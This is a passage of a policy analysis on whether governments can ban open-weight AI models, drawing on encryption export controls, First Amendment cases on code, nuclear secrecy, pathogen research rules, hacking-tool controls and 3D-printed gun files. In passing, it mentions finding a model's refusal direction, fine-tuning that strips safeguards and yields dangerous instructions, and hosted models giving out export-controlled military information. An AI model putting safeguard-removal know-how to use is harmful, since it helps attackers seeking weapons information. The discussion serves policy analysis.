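But the two attacks also show how long people keep using outdated software. If a ban stopped developers from publishing new open-weight models, hospitals and small companies might rely for years on old ones with known faults.

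#### Technical limits

Less than four years after officials set the 40-bit limit, a student could break encryption of that strength. The unchanged limit became more restrictive as computers improved, because 40-bit encryption protected users less and less. A compute threshold for models would also go out of date. If unchanged, it lets more dangerous models through as training methods improve, and a growing number of harmless models may exceed it as developers use more computation. A law with such a threshold therefore needs a way to revise it quickly in either direction.

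#### How many users matter

Export controls could benefit the NSA even if many people evaded them, as long as most foreigners kept using weak encryption. A ban on open weights could likewise reduce harms that depend on large numbers of casual offenders, such as sexual images of classmates, even if some people evaded it. But one capable group with a copy of a model may be enough to produce a biological weapon, in which case a ban would help only by keeping the model from that group.

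## Whether publishing weights is protected speech in the United States

A US ban on publishing model weights would raise the question of whether publishing them is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government restriction. The academics who sued over encryption controls raised the same question about their own work. If publishing weights is speech, an outright ban might fail in court and a licensing law would need deadlines and court review; otherwise, Congress can choose almost any form of ban.

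Courts use three main tests, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| If a court treats publishing weights as | What the government must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conduct | A rational reason for the rule | Most bans survive |
| Conduct with an expressive side | An important aim other than suppressing ideas, and a restriction no greater than that aim requires (intermediate scrutiny) | A targeted ban could survive |
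| Speech restricted because of its content | A compelling aim and a narrowly tailored rule (strict scrutiny) | Most bans fail |

Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

### What courts decided about code

#### Bernstein

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He built it around a one-way hash function, a calculation that turns a message into a short code and is very hard to reverse. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this absurd, and Snuffle showed how easily someone could turn a hash function into an encryption system. He described the method in a mathematical paper and in two programs that together filled fewer than four printed pages.

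Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish this work. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for both the paper and the programs. He sued in 1995, after about three years of dispute. The department then said that the rules did not cover the paper, but it still required a licence for the programs.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that the programs were speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. In 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's replacement rules. The government appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against it two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

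The appeal concerned source code, the text of a program that people write and read. Another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a chip runs. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher answered that a practical function does not by itself remove constitutional protection.

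The majority did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code because Bernstein had not tried to publish any. Judge T. G. Nelson, who dissented, considered source code mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. He wrote that most people who obtain it want to protect their messages and have no interest in discussing the code.

On 30 September 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and their order withdrew the May opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The larger panel never ruled. McCullagh (2003) reported that Patel dismissed the suit in October 2003, after the Bush administration said it would no longer try to enforce parts of the rules. The opinion people most often cite for the slogan "code is speech" therefore has no binding force, although other courts have drawn on its reasoning.

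#### Junger and Corley

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department required a licence for four of his five programs, but not for a printed textbook chapter that contained code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read either. It added that courts should still consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may restrict it. The court sent the case back to the lower court to consider the newly relaxed rules, without deciding whether any of the rules were valid.

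The third case concerned DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. Eight film studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, for posting it online. A trial court permanently barred Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. In *Universal City Studios Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the appeals court in New York agreed that code can be speech but upheld the order because the order targeted what DeCSS did, not any idea the program expressed. The law behind the order had survived its first constitutional challenge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*.

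Junger and Corley therefore both won on the principle that code can be speech, but neither won a right to publish.

No American court appears to have ruled on whether publishing weights is speech. In June 2026, after the government's action against Anthropic's models, Dean Ball asked which facts would make the best test case, in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. In the nearest pending dispute, which concerns a finished tool, xAI sued in July to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology. Masnick condemns the apps but considers the law far too broad.

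### The case against treating weights as speech

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that weights resemble object code more than source code because people can't read them and developers publish them for computers to run. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably does not cover weights, though it probably covers the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, describe weights as predominantly functional and treat distributing them as conduct.

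The Ninth Circuit left open whether object code is protected speech, although Mark and Scher write that it denied protection. Comparing weights to object code therefore settles less than it seems to. Specialists can also learn from weights. Arditi and colleagues, for example, needed them to find the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal.

Rozenshtein answers the argument that weights are speech because people learn from them by citing the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Kerr argues that taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, but that this does not make the padlock speech. If it did, robbing a bank would be protected because it teaches people how to rob banks. This is a good answer to the claim that all weights are speech, but it is less convincing against a researcher who publishes a particular set of weights to prove a point, as Bernstein did with his Snuffle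 code.

Some people compare weights to scientific data, such as seismograph readings, which the law may protect even though they mean little to a reader. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, and rarely to describe the world.

In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein add that a training program sets the weights, so no human writes them. The usual reply is that people choose the training data.

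### The case for treating them as speech

The lawyer Michel Paradis builds on that reply in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that a language model is a representation of a large body of speech that its developers have selected and arranged. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court described presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech as expressive. Paradis concludes that laws on the size, development or release of language models must pass strict scrutiny. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases a similar argument on developers' editorial control over training data.

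Paradis does not think it matters that people cannot read weights. Nobody can read the marks on a CD without a machine either, and the First Amendment protects instrumental music even though it states no idea. However, a CD player reproduces the song a musician recorded, while a model can produce any number of texts that nobody chose, including contradictory ones. Paradis acknowledges this difference but finds nothing in existing law that makes it decisive.

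Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein dispute that a model expresses its developer's views. Companies design general models to answer almost any question, so a model will give opinions that nobody at the company holds. *Moody* may also support Paradis's position less than it first appears to, because Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a platform that leaves an AI to remove hateful posts makes an expressive choice at all. In Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, Ball took such remarks as a sign that First Amendment challenges to burdensome AI rules might fail, though the Court did not decide the status of AI.

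Paradis limits the argument to language models and would treat a protein-folding model like other scientific data. The argument would therefore be less useful to developers of biological design tools, which include some of the models that worry governments most.

### Models as tools for speech

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that the First Amendment gives general AI models some protection, but less than it gives speech itself. They regard these models as tools that people use both to write, edit and send their own speech and to do work that expresses nothing, such as designing proteins.

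In 1983 the Supreme Court protected tools of expression when it struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, partly because an exemption left only a few large papers paying it. A developer might cite that case against a law whose thresholds cover only a handful of companies. The government would have a stronger defense than Minnesota had if it could show that those companies' models were the dangerous ones.

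The three professors think a safety law like California's vetoed SB 1047 would survive intermediate scrutiny, even if no developer could yet meet its standards. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it prevents protesters from burning effigies. They expect a court would strike down a rule if officials rejected safety reports without reading them or deliberately set a standard that nobody could ever meet. By this reasoning, a regulator acting in good faith could require open-weight models to keep refusing dangerous requests after fine-tuning.

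One difficulty with this view, according to Mark and Scher, is that regulators test language models by reading what they write, so a court might decide that a safety test restricts text because of its content and apply strict scrutiny. They think a narrow rule could pass even then, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop an American group from teaching peaceful methods to organisations listed as terrorist. But the law in *Holder* covered only help given to those organisations or in coordination with them, whereas a developer who publishes weights offers them to everyone.

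Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them "in a direct and material way", as the judges in *Junger* noted. To defend a ban, it would need to show what a release adds to existing dangers, and what the ban would achieve if a Chinese developer published a similar model a few weeks later. The evidence is stronger for sexual imagery than for biological weapons.

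### Prior restraint and licensing

A prior restraint stops people from publishing, whereas an ordinary criminal law punishes them afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because the public never sees what the government has suppressed, and because people censor themselves to stay on good terms with the officials who license publication.

Mark and Scher distinguish outright prohibitions from licensing systems. To justify a prohibition on protected speech, the government must prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice Potter Stewart set out this standard in 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a federal judge ruled that the government had met this standard in a dispute over a magazine article about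 the hydrogen bomb.

Licensing systems can survive more easily if they include safeguards. Most of these come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship:

1. The law gives officials clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
2. Officials decide within a short, fixed time.
3. A court can promptly review a refusal.
4. The government, not the applicant, has to justify the refusal.

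Judges disagree about whether the government must always go to court itself to defend denying a permit. A permit system needs fewer safeguards if its decisions don't depend on the content of the speech, as with permits for events in a park.

According to the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, the encryption rules failed the first three requirements. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

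Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections, although it is unclear whether weights are speech. This precaution is sensible because it gives the law a better chance of surviving if a court later treats weights as speech. If no court does, the government will have accepted some deadlines and lawsuits it could have avoided, but developers will still have gained protection against arbitrary refusals.

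The safeguards would be harder to apply to AI models than to films. A censor can watch a film in two hours, but a laboratory trial like the one with biology novices takes months. A regulator with a 60-day deadline would have to rely on quicker tests. The fourth safeguard also conflicts with approval systems in which the developer must prove that a model is safe, including the one Mark and Scher describe. A law could require the developer to supply test results but still make the government show why they justify a refusal.

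Developers can't recall published weights, so the timing of court review matters too. Under *Freedman*, a licensing law could keep a model unpublished while a court decides, as long as the case moves quickly.

The Trump administration's current system of reviews would fit these requirements poorly. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted in October that the government had not published the framework, so even the models it covered were unclear. If weights are speech, the government could hardly defend refusing a release under unpublished standards.

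### How the tests apply to three bans

#### A ban on publishing

If publishing weights were ordinary conduct, Congress could easily ban it. Under intermediate scrutiny, a ban on all weights would probably fail because it would cover thousands of small models that pose no serious danger. A ban limited to models that tests show can help with biological weapons would have a much better chance of surviving. Under strict scrutiny, even that ban would be in doubt, and the government might have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard.

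If legislators use a compute threshold, a court is less likely to call the law a restriction on content, because the threshold does not depend on what a model can say. However, compute is a crude measure of danger. Testing models for dangerous answers measures danger better, but a law based on such a test looks more like a rule about content.

A ban on Chinese models would mostly raise questions about Americans' rights, since foreign companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda, because the law burdened their right to receive it. TechFreedom relies partly on this right to receive information. Someone who wanted to download Qwen could make the same argument, but would first have to persuade a court that weights are information in this sense.

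#### A ban on a company's commercial use

A bank that uses Kimi K3 to sort invoices expresses nothing, so the government could probably forbid that use as it forbids other unsafe business equipment. A newspaper or game studio that writes with the model has a stronger First Amendment claim. Rozenshtein accepts that restrictions on weights could violate users' rights if they kept people from using models at all. But most users can use a hosted model instead, and a court would probably consider that.

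In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court relied mainly on the risk that China would collect Americans' data. That reasoning does not apply easily to an open-weight model that a company runs on its own servers. The government would need another reason to restrict such a model, such as the risk that it writes code with hidden flaws.

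Of the three bans, this one would be the easiest to defend in court, though it would do little against attackers.

#### A researcher's paper with weights attached

A university researcher who finds a new way to remove a model's safeguards might describe it in a paper and attach the altered weights so that others can check the result. The First Amendment clearly protects the paper. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an order against publishing such research as an outright prior restraint, which the government can rarely justify.

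The government might allow the paper and forbid only the file, as the State Department eventually did with Snuffle. The researcher could answer with the reasoning in *Bernstein*, where the majority held that having another way to express an idea does not excuse censorship. The weights are also part of the evidence, because a reader who can't test them has to trust the researcher's description.

The strongest case for protecting weights in court would be that of a researcher who releases them with a paper to support a scientific claim, particularly if the model were small and people could already download the original. But a court would hesitate to rule that an accompanying paper protects any file, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and many other developers publish technical reports with their models, and such a rule would protect most open-weight releases. The court could instead protect the researcher's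 weights because they support a particular scientific claim, and leave open whether ordinary commercial releases are protected.

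## Controls on nuclear, biological, hacking and weapon-design knowledge

Besides encryption, governments have tried to restrict other dangerous knowledge, including nuclear weapon designs, research on pathogens, hacking tools and files for printing guns. In most of these cases, the knowledge spread anyway once someone published it. The controls were more effective where a weapon also required a material that few people could get.

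### Nuclear weapon designs

In 1940, before any law required it, American physicists agreed to withhold papers on nuclear fission. One unpublished result was that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, whose own graphite measurements were wrong, chose heavy water instead, which was much scarcer, so withholding the result may have slowed them down. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer published on fission, and he warned Stalin that the United States was probably building a bomb.

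The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 legally requires secrecy for all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. The definition does not depend on the author, so the law also binds someone who works out a bomb design from library books, and it would apparently cover a design that an AI model put together from published papers.

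The breadth of these controls hindered scientists. In 1950 officials burned 3,000 copies of an issue of Scientific American because it contained an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. American researchers studying laser fusion, a possible energy source, could not openly discuss parts of their work until the government declassified much of the field in 1993, even though foreign scientists had published similar ideas.

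#### The Progressive

In 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources and interviews, without access to secret documents. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act to stop the article, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, and a federal court issued a restraining order on 9 March.

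Judge Robert Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let an amateur build one. A Macmillan media textbook quotes him as writing that a wrong decision against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

The order kept the article out of print for about six months. During the appeal, a researcher found declassified reports with much of the same information on the open shelves of a weapons laboratory's library. Other publications, including the Milwaukee Sentinel and Scientific American, printed their own articles on the hydrogen bomb, based largely on published material. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive ran the article as its cover story in November.

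No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. India and North Korea have since announced hydrogen bomb tests, but both had already built simpler nuclear weapons.

#### The role of fissile material

Even before the Progressive case, the government had evidence that secrecy about designs was a weak barrier. From 1964 to 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory had a few physicists with recent doctorates try to design a fission bomb using only published sources. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

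But they had no plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either usually takes a large industrial plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert such material from civilian plants, and the main suppliers of nuclear equipment coordinate their export rules.

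In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and no terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. Nuclear controls did not stop every determined state. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But even with stolen designs and government money, Pakistan needed many years to build a bomb.

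### Research on dangerous pathogens

#### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each submitted a paper describing changes that let H5N1 bird flu, or a hybrid virus carrying one of its genes, spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. The researchers wanted to know which mutations health agencies should watch for in wild viruses. In December a committee that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods or exact mutations.

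The committee wanted vetted scientists to receive the missing details, but officials found no workable way to arrange this. One obstacle was that the export law exemption for published research would not cover the withheld details. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full. The American committee examined revised versions in March and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Kawaoka's paper appeared in full in May and Fouchier's in June.

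The Dutch government objected separately that sending Fouchier's manuscript to the American journal Science was an export of controlled technology. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest and received one within days. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the licence had been necessary, rejecting the argument that the work was exempt as basic research. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a licence was needed.

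The dispute delayed the papers by several months, and flu researchers around the world paused similar experiments for about a year. Nobody is known to have misused the published methods, but biological attacks are so rare that this is weak evidence about the danger.

#### American rules in 2026

The United States now tries to control which experiments scientists carry out more than what they publish. On 20 July 2026 the White House approved a policy that replaces the 2024 rules, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* from ASPR, the federal health department's emergency preparedness office.

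The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. An independent board must review projects that might come close to these outcomes, normally within 90 days. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a banned result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The scientist and the institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years if such a result is not recognised and reported.

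The rules on information are much weaker. The policy suggests that journals consider extra review for risky papers. Scientists may design new biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign organisation or person on a list of concern. But the policy does cover plans to make such an agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban AI in hazardous biology. A group of federal agencies will monitor developments instead.

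SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that vague wording will make it harder to tell what the government will fund. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could be too loose or too strict. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) also reports this view and adds that 40 projects paused in 2025 remain on hold until federal agencies have set up the new reviews and issued detailed guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027. About half of the projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

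The American Society for Microbiology says the policy will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, the society's strategy officer, argues for spending on safer laboratories and training instead. The policy does allow work on vaccines and other medical countermeasures, so its effect depends largely on how reviewers handle borderline projects.

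#### Who can get around the rules

These rules mostly do not cover privately funded research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no general federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The main exception is a programme that controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2018 a privately funded Canadian team published an account of how it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail.

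Past attackers have struggled more with materials and skills than with access to papers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army laboratory who had the bacteria and knew how to handle them. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned it, and a state with its own laboratories could do so again regardless of what journals publish.

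### Hacking tools

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had earlier agreed on common encryption rules, added "intrusion software" to their export control lists. European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The new category described software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take or change data, or to make a program follow outside instructions.

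The members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Security researchers objected mainly to the word "technology". To prove that a piece of software has a flaw, a researcher often writes a small program that exploits the flaw and explains to the software's maker how the program works. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

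The Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. An American company might have needed one to discuss an ongoing attack with its own engineers abroad or with a foreign colleague in the same office. The proposal exempted freely published software, so it would have been easier for a researcher to publish an exploit than to send it privately to the company that needed to fix the flaw.

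The export rules discouraged some work even before the United States adopted them. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because it could not easily comply with the rules. Participants in the contest demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

The department withdrew its draft, and the American delegation, with help from security specialists such as Katie Moussouris, renegotiated the controls. In December 2017, four years after adopting the controls, the members exempted technology exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks. The American rules took effect in March 2022, with further exceptions.

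The controls did little to stop governments from buying spyware. Italy gave the company Hacking Team a broad export licence and revoked it only in 2016. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but largely follows its control lists. Its defence ministry approved sales of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, which customers used against journalists and politicians. A licensing system can restrain a company only if the company's government is willing to refuse a sale, and ordinary criminals had no reason to apply for a licence.

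### Files for printed guns

The dispute over 3D-printed guns is the closest of these cases to a ban on model weights, because the government tried to stop people from sharing a finished file. In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed posted the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them 100,000 times in two days, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The State Department then used its power over arms exports to tell the group to remove them.

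Defense Distributed complied on 9 May. Macpherson (2013) reported in *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay (Update)* that the files were on The Pirate Bay by the next day and that the site refused to take them down. The ABA Journal noted that copies had also reached websites abroad, beyond the control of American authorities.

#### Eleven years of lawsuits

Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015. The next year, the Fifth Circuit refused to lift the restriction on the company's 3D-printed gun files while the case continued, because it gave more weight to national security in the meantime. Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules* overstates this decision, which didn't settle whether the files were protected speech.

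The Trump administration agreed in a 2018 settlement to let the group publish, but several states persuaded a judge to block the change. In 2020 the Commerce Department took over export controls on most civilian guns and kept the licence requirement for posting gun files online in a form ready for a printer or machine tool. That requirement is an exception to the publication exemption, and the department could try to write a similar one for model weights.

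In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed, which took its files offline and mailed them to customers on memory sticks. That November the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey digital instructions that can program a printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient has a gun manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020 and now screens out unlicensed people in New Jersey.

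The Third Circuit rejected the group's challenge to this law on 12 February 2026. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Courts must consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, the code conveys. The court did not decide whether the gun files were speech because the group had not explained what they communicated and declined a chance to add details.

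If this reasoning applies to model weights, anyone challenging a ban on publishing them in the Third Circuit would have to show what the file communicates to a person. That requirement would again favour researchers over companies releasing a product. The court also remarked that laws against distributing ransomware do not automatically violate the First Amendment.

In August the group's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and the justices have not yet decided whether to take the case. The lawyers also ask whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, so the justices could take it without ruling on the question about code. Josh C, in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey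 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, points out that a refusal would leave the New Jersey ruling in place without making it a national precedent.

#### Files and parts

None of these lawsuits removed the Liberator from the internet. New Jersey's law changed how the original publisher distributes its files, which may deter some casual users in the state, but it did not stop others from developing better designs. In 2020 hobbyists released the FGC-9, a mostly printed semi-automatic gun made without the parts that European law restricts, and rebels in Myanmar have used it.

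Some authorities have tried to restrict physical supplies. American police recovered 27,490 suspected home-made guns in 2023, up from 1,629 in 2017. Many came from kits of nearly finished parts, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some kits as guns. New Jersey has sued a man it considers one of the largest suppliers of such products, according to Law360's *New Jersey AG Targets Pa. Ghost Gun Kit Seller*. San Diego County went further and sued a maker of 3D-printer plastic, according to *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties* (Edwards, 2026), published by a gun-rights website. Kit sellers are a plausible target because a nearly finished gun frame has few uses besides making a gun. Printer plastic has many ordinary uses and many suppliers, so restricting it would burden many people without preventing much gun-making.

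### Comparison with model weights

| | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Hacking tools | Printed guns | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a scarce physical input needed? | Yes, plutonium or enriched uranium | Partly; some pathogens are hard to get, but DNA is easy to order | No | No, apart from ammunition in some countries | Many advanced chips to train a frontier model, far fewer to run it |
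| Is the knowledge already public? | Principles yes, many engineering details no | Mostly | Much of it, but not the newest flaws | Yes | Most methods and all open-weight models, but not the leading closed models |
| Can suppliers be counted? | Yes | Partly; DNA makers and registered laboratories | Spyware companies yes, programmers no | Kit sellers partly, people sharing files no | Frontier developers yes, people with copies no |
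| Do major states agree? | Largely | On banning weapons, but not on research rules | Partly; China and Israel are outside Wassenaar | No | No |
| Does publication help defence? | Hardly | Often, for vaccines and disease monitoring | Yes, especially once a repair exists | Hardly | Often for software, unclear for biology |

Like nuclear weapons, frontier models require scarce inputs to produce, in this case thousands of chips that few developers have. Once a model's weights are released, however, anyone can copy the file, as with the design for a printed gun.

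### How well the pattern holds

These cases suggest that controls on scarce materials work better than controls on published information, but four cases are too few to prove it. Controls on materials are also not the only explanation for the limited spread of nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan could have built them but relied on American protection and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without such agreements, guarding uranium and plutonium would probably have achieved less.

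Material controls also depend on the material staying scarce. Khan's network found enough companies willing to sell centrifuge parts, and the 2001 anthrax attacker apparently already had legal access to the bacteria. For AI, smuggling has weakened controls on chips, and falling training costs may weaken them further.

Secrecy can also work for information that nobody has published. France tested its first fission bomb in February 1960 but did not test a hydrogen bomb until August 1968. For most of that time it lacked both the central design idea and enough enriched uranium. American secrecy therefore probably contributed to the delay, even though France had excellent physicists and the money to support them. By the same reasoning, protecting the weights of an unreleased model from theft is more promising than trying to withdraw a published one.

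#### What an attacker still needs

The harm someone intends determines what they need besides a model. Someone with a bomb design still needs fissile material, and someone with a file for a gun still needs a printer and ammunition. To attack a computer network, a person with a capable model needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, so once they have the model, a government has no physical step left to control.

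A biological attack still requires laboratory materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. These checks would hinder an attacker whether they learned the method from an open-weight model, a hosted model or a textbook. But NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that new American screening rules cover only federally funded science, and calls on Congress to extend them.

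Hosted models also spread controlled knowledge. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test in which a team including an expert on arms export rules asked public models from four leading American developers plain questions, without tricks. Every model gave information on at least one type of military equipment that would probably need an export licence. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. A ban on open weights would not have prevented these answers, though the providers could still add filters.

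#### Definitions and exemptions

Broad definitions restricted laser fusion research for decades, interfered with reports of software flaws until officials wrote exemptions, and have delayed tuberculosis projects since 2025. New Jersey's gun law, the fourth case, is narrower. The Third Circuit found that it does not cover the vast majority of computer code and file formats, and few researchers seem to need what it forbids.

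A law on model weights could easily repeat the Wassenaar mistake. Suppose a researcher in Canada discovers that a little fine-tuning makes an American company's open-weight model give dangerous instructions. The clearest proof is the altered model, and the company may need it to develop a defence. If the law forbids all transfers of such weights, the researcher could be punished for sending them to the company. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly avoids this through its exception for development and evaluation. Other bills would need a similar exception from the start, covering researchers who report a problem as well as developers who ask for a test.
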